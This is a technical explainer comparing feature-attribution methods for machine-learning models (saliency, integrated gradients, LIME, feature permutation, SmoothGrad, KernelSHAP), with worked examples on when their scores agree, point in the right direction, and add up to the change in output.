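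The variant is useful when small deviations are likely and their direction is unknown. In another example from Busch and colleagues, the craftswoman plans her apprentice's day and expects him to do slightly more or slightly less of each task than she asks. The model's output is the distance between a plan and the nearest limit on time or wood. If the plan lies at a limit, the distance is 0 and any deviation increases it, so the score is negative. She can read a negative score as a warning that the plan leaves no room for mistakes. The journal version describes a negative score as a sign that random changes reduce the distance on average. But the formula subtracts the new output from the original one, so a reduction would make the score positive.

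Small modifications turn these scores into LIME's. Busch and colleagues tried four altered copies of the input, each with one feature raised or lowered by 0.1. They treated upward and downward changes separately and divided each difference in output by the change that caused it. In the running example, the upward change to x1 gives 0.51 / 0.1 = 5.1 and the downward change gives −0.49 / −0.1 = 4.9, which average to 5. Both changes to x2 give 2, so the scores are (5, 2), the same as LIME's. In their own test, the modified scores were identical to those of LIME without a penalty, and they report that the difference is barely visible in most other cases. The two methods can therefore give very different scores from the same altered inputs, because single-input permutation averages away the direction of each change, while LIME keeps it.

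The table's tick for "perturbation-based" also depends on which form of feature permutation it describes. The single-input variant generates data around the input point, as Busch and colleagues' definition requires. Dataset permutation, the best-known form, would get a cross under that definition because it has no input point, and the values it moves between rows can come from anywhere in the data. In the four-row example, reversing the order of the values moves 3 into the row that held 0, the largest change possible. Captum uses the term more broadly and also applies it to shuffling whole batches.

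### Altered inputs unlike any real data

Like IG, whose path passes through tiny flats, LIME and feature permutation often rely on the model's behaviour at inputs unlike any in its training data. A photograph with half its regions blacked out is unlike anything in a normal training set, and a sentence with half its words missing may have no meaning. Dataset permutation uses only values that occur in the data, but it can combine them unrealistically. For example, shuffling the floor areas in a table of flats can produce a flat of 25 square metres with four bedrooms.

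*Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou, 2021) objects to dataset permutation because shuffling one of two correlated features separates values that normally occur together. The model then has to predict for combinations outside its training data, and the feature's score partly reflects those predictions.

The four-row example can show the problem if the two features are always equal, making the rows (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The models 2·x1 + x2 and 2·x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)² then both predict every label perfectly, because the second model's extra term is zero in every row. No test on data of this kind could tell them apart. But reversing x1 produces the rows (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), where the extra term is not zero. The scores for reversing x1 and x2 are 20 and 5 for the first model and 61 and 46 for the second, and the whole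 difference comes from inputs that never occur.

One remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only between rows where the other features have similar values. For example, it would swap floor areas only between flats with the same number of bedrooms, so the altered flats would remain plausible. However, this changes the meaning of the score. A conditional score measures what a feature adds once the others are known, and two features that carry the same information add nothing to each other. In the four rows where x1 always equals x2, no two rows share a value of x2, so x1 can't move and scores zero. The same holds for x2, although the model uses both features and would fail without them.

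Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice for methods that explain a single prediction by removing features. The replacement values can ignore the remaining features or depend on them, and the two options give the same results only if the features are independent. Replacements that depend on the other features keep the inputs realistic, but they require estimating how each feature varies with all the others, which is difficult when there are many. A developer who wants to know how a model reacts to strange inputs may also prefer replacements that ignore the other features, since they produce combinations that the data doesn't contain.

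The problem is smaller in the experiments behind the table. For most of them, Busch and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 random plans that covered the whole region of feasible plans and included about as many infeasible ones, so a slightly altered plan is usually still the kind of plan the network was trained on. They can also check the network's output for any plan against the correct output calculated from the linear program, whereas a developer explaining a rent model has no correct rent for a flat that doesn't exist.

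## What separates gradient-based from perturbation-based methods

Gradient-based methods need the model's derivatives, while perturbation-based methods need only its outputs. This difference determines which models a method can explain and how much computation it takes, but it is a poor predictor of the scores. In the running example, saliency, which is gradient-based, and LIME, which is perturbation-based, both gave (5, 2). Single-input permutation is also perturbation-based, but its expected scores were (−0.01, 0).

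PyTorch's tutorial *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) separates gradient-based from perturbation-based methods in roughly the same way as the comparison table, although it doesn't require the altered inputs to be near the original.

### Access and cost

According to Captum's comparison matrix, saliency and IG work on any model that a differentiable function can represent, and feature permutation works on any model. The matrix has no row for LIME, but LIME, like feature permutation, needs only the model's outputs.

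Each tree in a random forest applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the floor area is above 50 square metres, and then returns a fixed number. The forest's output is flat between the thresholds and jumps at them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. This makes saliency useless, but LIME and permutation can still compare outputs on both sides of a threshold. LIME also works on a model on a company's server when a customer can only send inputs and read outputs. Saliency doesn't, because the customer can't run backpropagation.

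The linear programs were a similar case. A plan is either feasible or not, so feasibility has no useful derivative, and saliency and IG needed a neural network to approximate the feasibility rule. LIME and permutation could have been applied to the rule directly, because the researchers could calculate the correct answer for any plan.

The methods also differ in how many passes through the model they need. The table below gives the number for one input. The saliency, IG and permutation rows follow Captum's matrix, and the LIME row follows from LIME's procedure.

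| Method | Type of pass | Number of passes | With 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | forward and backward | 1 | 1 |
| IG | forward and backward | one per step | 50, with 50 steps |
| Feature permutation | forward only | one per feature | 10,000 |
| LIME | forward only | one per altered copy | at least 10,001 without a penalty |

The single-input variant of permutation repeats the procedure for ten copies, which brings its total to 100,000. LIME needs at least 10,001 copies because it has to fit 10,000 weights and one intercept. With fewer copies, infinitely many linear models fit the outputs perfectly, and the penalty determines which one LIME reports.

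Perturbation methods sometimes need less compute than gradient methods. For the two-feature rent model, single-input permutation needs 20 forward passes, fewer than IG needs with 50 steps. Users can also reduce the number of passes by grouping features. A photograph divided into 40 regions has only 40 features to permute, regardless of how many pixels it contains.

A user without access to derivatives can estimate them by raising each feature slightly, one at a time, and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature. For n features, this takes n + 1 forward passes. The result approximates saliency, even though the procedure only alters inputs and compares outputs.

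### The linear-program experiments

Busch and colleagues compared the scores of the four methods on a linear program with two features, the craftswoman's tables and wooden horses. They turned each plan into a number in five ways, which they call encodings:

- *Feasibility* is 1 if the plan satisfies every constraint and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Gain-penalty* is the value of a feasible plan. An infeasible plan gets the value of the nearest feasible one, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between them.
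- *Boundary distance* is the smallest entry of b − Ax, which is the room left under the tightest constraint. It is negative if the plan breaks a constraint.
- *Absolute boundary distance* is the same number without its sign.
- *Vertex distance* is the distance to the nearest corner of the feasible region. If the program has an optimal plan, at least one lies at a corner.

In the 2022 version, they trained a seven-layer network on each encoding. They then used each method to score a 100 by 73 grid of plans and drew maps coloured by the sum of the two features' scores. They ran LIME and permutation with several maximum perturbation sizes.

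The absolute boundary distance shows the differences between the methods well. It is zero where a plan reaches a limit and rises on both sides. Inside the feasible region, more work brings the craftswoman closer to the limit, so saliency is negative. Saliency is positive beyond the limit and zero on it. LIME showed the same pattern when the perturbations were small and a less distinct one when they were large. Permutation gave scores near zero on both sides of the limit and negative scores at the limit, as in the example of the apprentice.

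Permutation also gave positive scores to plans on ridges. With the vertex distance, a plan halfway between two corners is as far from a corner as it can be in that area, so a step towards either one lowers the output. The scores were higher for the horizontal feature because the two corners were further apart horizontally, and a sideways step shortened the distance more.

The scores from Integrated Gradients add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, so each map of summed scores reproduced the encoding, shifted by a constant.

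The evidence for the similarity between LIME and saliency is visual. Busch and colleagues do not report a correlation or an average difference between the two sets of scores. The maps also add the features' scores together, so scores of (5, 2) and (2, 5) would have the same colour. The researchers state that the similarity also holds for individual features, and show separate maps for the vertex distance.

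They then tested the feasibility encoding on a program with five features and three constraints. One plan was infeasible because it used 1.51 units where the third constraint allowed 1.44. All four methods concentrated on the last three features, which contributed most to the violation. Permutation probably agreed with the others because the plan lay near the border, where only changes in one direction can make it feasible, so the effects don't cancel. But the researchers show only two plans from this program, which is too few to tell how often the methods agree.

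The 2025 version adds the program with 10,000 features and 30 constraints. Busch and colleagues report an accuracy of 78% for the network, compared with 66.67% for always guessing the more common answer. The largest scores from both saliency and IG mostly had the signs that the constraints would suggest. The researchers did not find the permutation and LIME results very useful or interesting and left them for future work, without explaining why. The largest experiment therefore provides no evidence that LIME and saliency agree. One reason for the poor results may be the number of copies that LIME needs at this size, and another may be that rises and falls cancel out in permutation.

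### LIME with very small changes

Busch and colleagues conjecture from the maps that LIME's scores approach saliency's as the changes to the input shrink to zero. Saliency is based on a linear approximation of the model whose weights are the partial derivatives. Very close to the input, a smooth model's outputs almost equal this approximation, so a linear model fitted to them must have nearly the same weights.

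The running example is too simple to test this, because LIME gives (5, 2) for changes of plus or minus 1 as well as 0.1. The function has no terms beyond the second power, and the effects of its curvature cancel when the copies lie evenly around the input. A cubic function shows the convergence better. Take f(x) = x³ at x = 0, with copies at h and −h. The outputs are h³ and −h³, and the slope of the line through them is

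(h³ − (−h³)) / 2h = h².

Saliency gives 0, the derivative at 0. LIME gives 1 for h = 1, 0.01 for h = 0.1 and 0.0001 for h = 0.01. Its scores approach 0 as h shrinks but never equal it.

The limit holds under these conditions:

- The model is differentiable at the input.
- LIME changes the values of the features by small amounts and does not hide them or sort them into categories.
- The linear model has an intercept.
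- The copies vary in every direction, and there are at least as many copies as unknowns in the linear model.
- There is no penalty, or the penalty shrinks fast enough as the changes get smaller.

Distance weights make no difference in the limit as long as they don't exclude too many copies. If the outputs lie on a straight line, every weighting gives the same line.

The first condition fails at a kink, such as the one in ReLU(x) at x = 0, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. Copies at h and −h give outputs h and 0, so LIME's score is 1/2 however small h is, while neural network software usually returns a derivative of 0 at that point. At a jump, where the output goes from 0 to 1 between the two copies, LIME's score is 1/(2h). It grows without limit as h shrinks, from 5 at h = 0.1 to 50 at h = 0.01. Busch and colleagues saw LIME's scores grow this way at the border of the feasible region.

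Rounding also limits how small the changes can usefully be. Networks often calculate with single-precision numbers, which are about 0.0000005 apart near 6. In the running example, raising x1 by 0.000001 raises the output by 0.000005, only about ten times that spacing. Rounding can then noticeably distort the slope, so the smallest possible change is a poor choice for estimating the derivative.

### The effect of a fixed penalty

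With a fixed ridge penalty, as in the experiments, the limit is not saliency but zero.

Suppose LIME draws n copies of the input, each feature changes by plus or minus h, and all combinations occur equally often. If s is the slope that LIME would find without a penalty and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ridge weight w minimises

n·h²·(s − w)² + λ·w².

The first term is the error from using w instead of s, and the second is the penalty. The minimum is at

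w = s · n·h² / (n·h² + λ).

As h shrinks, the error term shrinks with its square, but the penalty stays the same. Eventually the cheapest choice is a weight close to zero. In the running example, with 100 copies, an unpenalised intercept and λ = 1, the scores are:

| Size of change h | n·h² | Share of the slope that remains | LIME's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% | (4.95, 1.98) |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% | (2.5, 1) |
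| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | (0.05, 0.02) |

Saliency gives (5, 2), so the smallest changes produce the worst match. Busch and colleagues noticed that LIME's scores fell as the changes shrank, and correctly attributed this to the penalty. Their LIME maps could still look increasingly like saliency's, because all the scores shrink by the same factor and the pattern stays visible if each map has its own colour scale. But taken literally, their conjecture is false for the ridge formula in their journal version, where λ is 1.

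The pattern holds only if all the features change by similar amounts. If x1 changes by 0.05 and x2 by 1, the penalty shrinks the first slope to 20% of its value and the second to 99%. The scores are then (1, 1.98), so the feature with the smaller slope ranks first. In a table of flats, choosing between square metres and square feet could change the ranking in the same way.

The simplest way to fix the limit is to drop the penalty. A user can also add copies, but with h = 0.01 it takes a million of them to keep 99% of the slope. Another solution, which needs fewer copies, is to divide every change by h before the fit and the weights by h afterwards. The share of the slope that remains is n/(n + λ), or 99% for 100 copies, whatever the size of the changes.

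### Turning feature permutation into a slope

Busch and colleagues also conjecture that adding directedness to single-input permutation would make it behave almost identically to LIME. The modification described earlier adds directedness by dividing each change in output by the signed change in the feature.

Adding a term for curvature to the linear approximation explains why it works. If feature i changes by δ, and F′ and F″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to that feature, the output changes by about

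δ·F′ + ½·δ²·F″.

The first term, which contains the slope, changes sign depending on whether the feature went up or down, while the second, which contains the curvature, does not. Single-input permutation averages the change in output and reverses its sign. Upward and downward changes are equally likely, so the slope term cancels and the score is about −½·F″ times the average of δ². For x1 in the running example, F″ is 2 and δ² is 0.01, which gives the −0.01 found earlier.

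Dividing by δ first reverses this, because the result is F′ + ½·δ·F″, where the curvature term changes sign with δ. For x1 the result is 5 + δ, which is why the earlier values of 5.1 and 4.9 averaged to exactly 5.

The conjecture is therefore right for smooth models and small changes, but the modified score measures slope instead of the curvature that permutation responds to. This sensitivity to curvature also explains why permutation highlighted valleys and ridges in the maps, since the output curves most there.

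The agreement with LIME is close but not exact because LIME gives large changes more influence. For x³ at 0, each change δ gives a slope of δ². If the changes are spread evenly between −h and h, the plain average slope is about 0.33·h². A fitted line weights each slope by the square of its change and gives 0.6·h². Both tend to zero as h shrinks. If LIME also changes several features in the same copy, interactions between them can add small differences.

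### Proved results about LIME

Mathematical work on LIME began before the linear-program experiments, and much of it concerns versions that behave differently from the one in the comparison table. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed LIME for tables of numbers. This version doesn't fit a line to the feature values themselves:

1. It divides the range of each feature into boxes that hold equal shares of the training data, usually four.
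2. For each copy, it picks a box at random for every feature and draws a value from that box.
3. It replaces each value by 1 if it lies in the same box as the original input, and by 0 if it doesn't.
4. It fits a linear model to these ones and zeros, giving nearby copies more weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the weights that this procedure gives for a linear model when it uses no penalty and many copies. Each weight is proportional to the partial derivative for that feature. Their formula in effect multiplies this derivative by the difference between the feature's average value inside the input's box and its average value outside, with nearby copies counting for more.

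That multiplier differs from feature to feature. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's tests, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2 and eight other features had no effect. LIME correctly gave the unused features scores near zero. But it gave x1 and x2 scores of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though their slopes are equally steep. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not give much weight to the size of the scores.

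The multiplier can be negative. Suppose the flats in the smallest quarter by floor area average 35 square metres and the others average 75. The rent model adds 12 per square metre, so for a flat in the smallest quarter, ignoring the distance weights, LIME's score for floor area is 12 × (35 − 75) = −480, although a larger flat would cost more. The score means that being in the smallest quarter lowers the rent. This version of LIME therefore lacks directedness.

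LIME doesn't tend to saliency when the neighbourhood shrinks, either. The bandwidth controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. If it is very small, only copies in the same boxes as the input count. All their features are then 1, so the linear model has no variation to learn from. A feature's score can also vanish at less extreme settings. When Garreau and von Luxburg lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 in the test above, x2 lost its score but x1 did not. At that setting, the average value of x2 was the same inside and outside the box.

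*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a longer analysis, covers the default implementation and nonlinear models. For models that divide the inputs into regions and return a constant in each, as decision trees do, Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME produces artefacts that may mislead users. So although LIME can run on models without useful derivatives, its scores may not describe those models well.

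When LIME hides features, its scores can be closer to IG's than to saliency's. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's score for an image region resembles the sum of the IG scores inside it. In the running example, hiding features also gave the same scores as IG, (5, 1). For text, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives formulas for LIME and gradient explanations of a model based on attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh the words of a text. The formulas share their leading term but otherwise differ considerably.

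### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is gradient-based and perturbation-based at once. Its inventors wanted to make saliency maps less noisy. A network's derivatives can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the input with random noise added:

SG(x) = (1/m)·Σk ∇F(x + εk).

Here ∇F is the gradient, m is the number of copies, and εk is the noise in copy k, which is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

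SmoothGrad would count as both gradient-based and perturbation-based under the definitions of Busch and colleagues, because it calculates gradients and generates data around the input. The two properties can therefore overlap, although they look mutually exclusive in that comparison because each of its four methods has exactly one. Captum implements SmoothGrad through NoiseTunnel, which can add noise to any of Captum's attribution methods, and the comparison matrix leaves NoiseTunnel's type blank.

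The saturated network from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is flat at x = 2, so saliency is 0 there. With noise of σ = 1, about 16% of SmoothGrad's copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so its expected score is about 0.16. The noise lets SmoothGrad capture part of the rise that saliency misses, without needing a baseline.

A year before Busch and colleagues published their conjecture, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, had proved a closely related result. They compared SmoothGrad with a simplified LIME, called C-LIME, that draws copies from the same Gaussian distribution and fits a linear model without boxes, distance weights or a penalty. With enough copies, the two methods give the same scores. If each feature's noise is independent and has standard deviation σ, the score of feature i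 is

cov(ai, F(a)) / σ²,

where a is a random copy and cov is the covariance, which measures how far the feature and the output rise and fall together. Averaging the model's slopes thus gives the same answer as fitting a line to its outputs.

This equality depends on the Gaussian distribution. For x³ at 0, the expected scores are:

| Distribution of the copies | SmoothGrad | LIME without a penalty |
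|---|---|---|
| h or −h, equally often | 3h² | h² |
| Evenly spread from −h to h | h² | 0.6h² |
| Gaussian, standard deviation h | 3h² | 3h² |

All six scores tend to saliency's score of 0 as h shrinks, but only the Gaussian copies make the two methods agree before that.

The paper's theorem is too broad in covering any function, because the equality between SmoothGrad and C-LIME fails if the output jumps. Suppose f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, and a randomly perturbed input almost never lands exactly there, so SmoothGrad gives 0. C-LIME at x = 0 compares outputs on both sides of the jump and gives about 0.4/σ. Whether a method uses slopes or outputs therefore still matters for decision trees and exact feasibility rules.

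Agarwal and colleagues tested the equality on small neural networks trained on simulated data, the finances of 10,503 Polish companies and 12,330 visits to online shops. With σ = 1, the average difference between the two methods' scores fell as the number of copies grew and was already small at about 100. These networks had at most 15 features and no jumps, so the tests suited the theorem well.

The result doesn't cover Busch and colleagues' version of LIME, which uses a ridge penalty and limits the size of each change, whereas Gaussian noise has no such limit. But it supports the idea behind their conjecture. If the derivatives vary smoothly, SmoothGrad's average approaches the derivative at the input as σ shrinks, and so C-LIME's expected scores must approach it too.

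### Neighborhoodness and directedness

The two properties that Busch and colleagues added to the table describe the scores better than the split between gradients and perturbations does. Neighborhoodness is how far from the input a method evaluates the model. Saliency evaluates it only at the input. For LIME, SmoothGrad and single-input permutation, the user's settings for the size of the changes limit the distance.

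How local IG is also depends on a setting, the baseline. In the running example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1.9, 0.9) changes the IG scores to (0.485, 0.195). Dividing each score by the feature's change of 0.1 gives average slopes of (4.85, 1.95), close to saliency's (5, 2).

The choice of distance involves a trade-off. Agarwal and colleagues proved that when the input moves by a small amount, the expected scores of SmoothGrad and C-LIME change by at most that amount times M/(2σ), where M is the steepest slope of the model. Halving σ shrinks the region the scores describe but doubles this bound, so the scores may also vary more from one input to the next. Busch and colleagues similarly observe that larger changes protect LIME against local errors in the network, while smaller ones describe the input more precisely.

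The methods can also be grouped by how far from the input they evaluate the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) groups saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME together as approximations of the model near the input. It places IG in a separate group with SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, because both depend on a baseline that may be far from the input. This grouping separates the two gradient methods in the table, saliency and IG. LIME fits the first group when it makes small numerical changes to the input, but when it hides features, it also compares the input with a baseline.

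*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju, 2022) treats LIME, SmoothGrad, saliency, IG and several other methods as ways of approximating a model by a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they approximate the model and in how they measure the error. LIME looks for the linear function whose outputs are closest to the model's. SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes over a cloud of points around the input, which gives the set of slopes with the smallest mean squared difference from the model's. IG also averages slopes, but along a line, and then multiplies the averages by the features' changes. In this framework, the use of derivatives is one choice among several. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper to support their view that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

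LIME and saliency are both directed, and the experiments also grouped them together, but two directed methods can disagree about the direction. For example, let f(x) = x³ − 0.1x at x = 0. The derivative is −0.1, so a tiny increase in x lowers the output. LIME with copies at 1 and −1 gives +0.9, because the output is higher at 1 than at −1. With copies at 0.1 and −0.1, it gives −0.09. All three scores count as directed because Busch and colleagues' definition doesn't fix the size of the increase. Readers therefore need to know how large the changes to x were before they act on the sign of a LIME score.

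## Completeness: what must add up, and which methods achieve it

Directedness concerns the sign of each score, while completeness fixes their sum as the change in output from the baseline to the input:

a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness is also called summation to delta, efficiency or local accuracy. It gives the scores the same unit as the output, so a reader can add them up over any group of features. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given protein, using the molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms as features. Pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. Because the total is fixed, a reader can work out that the single atoms contributed the remaining 57% or so. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such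 as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the likeliest label.

### Why integrated gradients adds up

The proof reduces many features to a single variable. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in g is the integral of its slope:

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

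As α grows, feature i moves at the constant speed xi − x′i. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of each feature's speed times its partial derivative:

g′(α) = Σi (xi − x′i)·∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi.

Integrating this sum term by term gives the IG formula for each feature, so the IG scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

In the running example, F = x1² + x1·x2 with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output along the line is 6α² and its slope is 12α. The first feature contributes 2 × 5α = 10α of that slope and the second 1 × 2α = 2α. Their integrals are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.

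The proof by Sundararajan and colleagues requires a continuous output whose partial derivatives are continuous almost everywhere, which holds for networks built from the usual components. But "almost everywhere" refers to the whole input space, and the proof uses only the points on the line from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x1 = x2, and the whole line lies on that kink, so IG is undefined.

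Software still returns scores for this function. If the programmer writes it as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 and the software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, the scores are (0, 1). The equivalent formula ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives (1, 0). Both pairs add up to the correct total, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the problem. For ordinary networks, completeness holds if the output is continuous along the line and differentiable at all but a few points on it.

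### Slopes at a single point

The saliency scores in the running example, 5 and 2, add up to 7, while the output changes by 6. The scores are rates, so their sum need not equal the change in output. In the rent model, the sum of 62 mixes euros per square metre with euros per balcony. Measuring the floor area in square feet lowers the sum to about 51 without changing the predicted rent. The sum can therefore equal the change in output only by coincidence, as it does for f(x) = x between 0 and 1. Saliency also has no baseline, so the right-hand side of the equation is undefined.

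Gradient times input has the right unit and an implied baseline of zero, but its total in the running example is 12. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains why. If multiplying every feature by a positive number t multiplies the output by t^k, then

Σi xi·∂F/∂xi = k·F(x).

Doubling both features in the running example quadruples the output, so k is 2 and the gradient times input scores add up to twice the output. In the rent model k is 1, so they add up to the correct total of 770. A network also has k = 1 if it uses only ReLUs and its layers add no constants (biases). Gradient times input is then complete for a zero baseline and gives the same scores as IG, but most networks have biases.

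### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is a perturbation-based method that sets one feature to zero and records how far the output falls. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore scores 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at (0, 0). In the running example, the scores are 6 and 2. Their total of 8 is too high because it counts the product's contribution of 2 twice. The total can also be too low. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), both features score 0 because removing either one leaves the other to keep the output at 1.

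Ancona and colleagues point out that an occlusion score is also a feature's value multiplied by the output's average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Each score therefore comes from a separate line that ends at the input but starts at a different point. The scores add up to the total change in the output if the features don't interact, as in a linear model.

One remedy is to remove the features in sequence without putting any back. In the running example, removing x1 first gives (6, 0) and removing x2 first gives (4, 2), the same scores as the two paths that change one feature before the other. The scores are complete in either order because each step starts where the previous one ended. Averaging them over every order gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Here it is (5, 1), the same as IG.

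DeepLIFT was designed to be complete, but it can fail when a network multiplies signals together. Like saliency, it works backwards through the network, but it replaces the slope of each ReLU with the average slope between the baseline and the input. Ancona and colleagues show that it isn't complete for the function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). At (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 1, but DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. IG gives 3/4 and 1/4. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, often multiply signals, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results for them.

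The single-input variant of feature permutation also changes one feature at a time, but with small random changes instead of a baseline. In the running example, its expected scores are −0.01 and 0, which add up to −0.01 rather than 6.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Busch and colleagues used a version of LIME that slightly changes the feature values. In the running example, its scores are (5, 2), and they fail to add up for the same reason as saliency's.

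LIME with hidden features compares the input with a baseline, but its linear model doesn't have to match the original model at either point. On the four copies of the running example, the weights are (5, 1) and the intercept is −0.5, so the linear model gives −0.5 at the baseline instead of 0, and 5.5 at the input instead of 6. The two errors are equal, so the weights still add up to 6.

With two features, LIME's scores always add up to the difference between the output with both features visible and the output with both hidden, provided LIME uses all four copies, weights them equally and adds no penalty. Captum's default distance weights raise the total to about 6.3. With three features, the equality can fail even with equal weights. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), one of the eight possible copies has an output of 1 and the rest have 0. The average output is 1/4 when a given feature is visible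 and 0 when it is hidden, so each feature scores 1/4 and the total is 3/4 instead of 1.

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same kind of linear model but makes it complete. A copy with s of its d features visible gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s)·s·(d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. The denominator is zero when no features or all features are visible, so the weight of those two copies is infinite. Sarpong and Commey explain that KernelSHAP handles them as constraints:

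w0 = F(x′) and w0 + w1 + … + wd = F(x).

Subtracting one constraint from the other gives the completeness equation. In the running example, the constraints require w0 = 0 and w1 + w2 = 6. The two remaining copies are (2, 0), with output 4, and (0, 1), with output 0. If w1 and w2 didn't have to add up to 6, the best fit would be w1 = 4 and w2 = 0. That total is 2 too low, and because the two copies count equally, the fit adds 1 to each weight and returns w1 = 5 and w2 = 1. For x1·x2·x3, the same method returns 1/3 for each feature.

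Lundberg and Lee proved that the result equals the Shapley value if the fit uses every possible copy. Twenty features give more than a million copies, so in practice users draw a sample. The constraints hold for any sample, so the scores add up exactly even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

The table therefore correctly marks LIME as incomplete, both for the version in the experiments and for LIME's usual settings. But a method that fits a linear model to altered inputs can still be complete, as KernelSHAP is.

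### Totals for a whole dataset

The equation doesn't apply to dataset permutation, which measures a rise in error rather than a change in output. A similar equation for errors also fails. For the model 2·x1 + x2 and the four rows (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), reversing x1 raises the mean squared error by 20 and reversing x2 raises it by 5. Reversing both changes the predictions by 9, 3, −3 and −9, which raises the error by 45 rather than by the sum of the separate increases, 25.

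Other dataset-level scores do have a fixed total. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, divide up the correlation between a model's predictions and the correct answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate IG scores for every row, averaged over baselines drawn from the dataset.
2. Multiply each row's scores by the amount by which its correct answer exceeds the average answer.
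3. Average the results over all rows.
4. Divide by the standard deviations of the predictions and of the answers.

With several baselines, the IG scores of a row add up to its output minus the average output at the baselines. This makes the final scores add up to the correlation. In the four-row example, the final scores are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1 because the model predicts every answer exactly.

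Lelièvre and Chen applied the method to a network that estimated the contrast of a photograph from the viewer's brain activity, with a correlation of 0.56. They added up the scores within each brain region and found a strongly positive total for the first visual area and negative totals for the next few. They think the regions with negative totals are more likely to be correcting overestimates from the first area than making the network perform worse. So the meaning of the parts can be disputed even when their total is exact.

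### Too few steps

In practice, IG scores add up only approximately, because a sum approximates the integral. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper divides the line into m steps and takes the slope at the end of each. In the running example, the slopes increase towards the input, so this formula gives a total of 6·(1 + 1/m) instead of 6. Taking the slope in the middle of each step gives exactly 6, because the slopes increase at a constant rate, so the errors in the two halves of each step cancel.

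| Steps | Total with slopes at the end of each step | Total with slopes at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 50 | 6.12 | 6 |
| 300 | 6.02 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, and 20 steps give an error of exactly 5% here. They advise developers to compare the total with the change in output and to add steps if the two don't match.

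Steep slopes need more steps. Suppose f(x) is 0 up to x = 0.505, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.515 and stays there. With baseline 0 and input 1, the correct total is 1. With fifty steps and gradients taken at the endpoints, the total is 0, because the nearest endpoints, 0.50 and 0.52, fall on either side of the rise. With gradients taken at the midpoints, the total is 100/50 = 2, because one midpoint falls at 0.51, where the slope is 100. The networks that Busch and colleagues trained to recognise feasible plans have steep slopes like this at the border of the feasible region.

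A correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores. For example, the function (x1 − x2)·(x1 + x2)² is 0 everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the exact IG scores are about 1.33 and −1.33. Five steps, with the slope taken at the end of each, give 1.76 and −1.76, which are 32% too large, but the total is still 0. The recommended check therefore detects only some cases where there are too few steps.

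### Jumps and linear-program solvers

More steps don't help if the output jumps. Suppose f is 0 below x = 1 and 1 from there on, with baseline 0 and input 2. The slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so IG gives a score of 0 although the output rises by 1. The completeness proof doesn't apply because f isn't continuous. The same happens with a random forest. KernelSHAP remains complete in these cases because it compares outputs and doesn't use slopes.

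In *Machines Explaining Linear Programs*, Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues (2022) applied IG directly to linear programs, without training a network first. The inputs were the program's constraints A and b and its objective weights c, and the output was either the best plan or that plan's value. They report that IG is complete for neural networks but not for linear programs, though they give no proof or worked example. In discussing a related property, they explain that a program can have several equally good plans and the solver returns only one, so the scores depend on which plan it returns.

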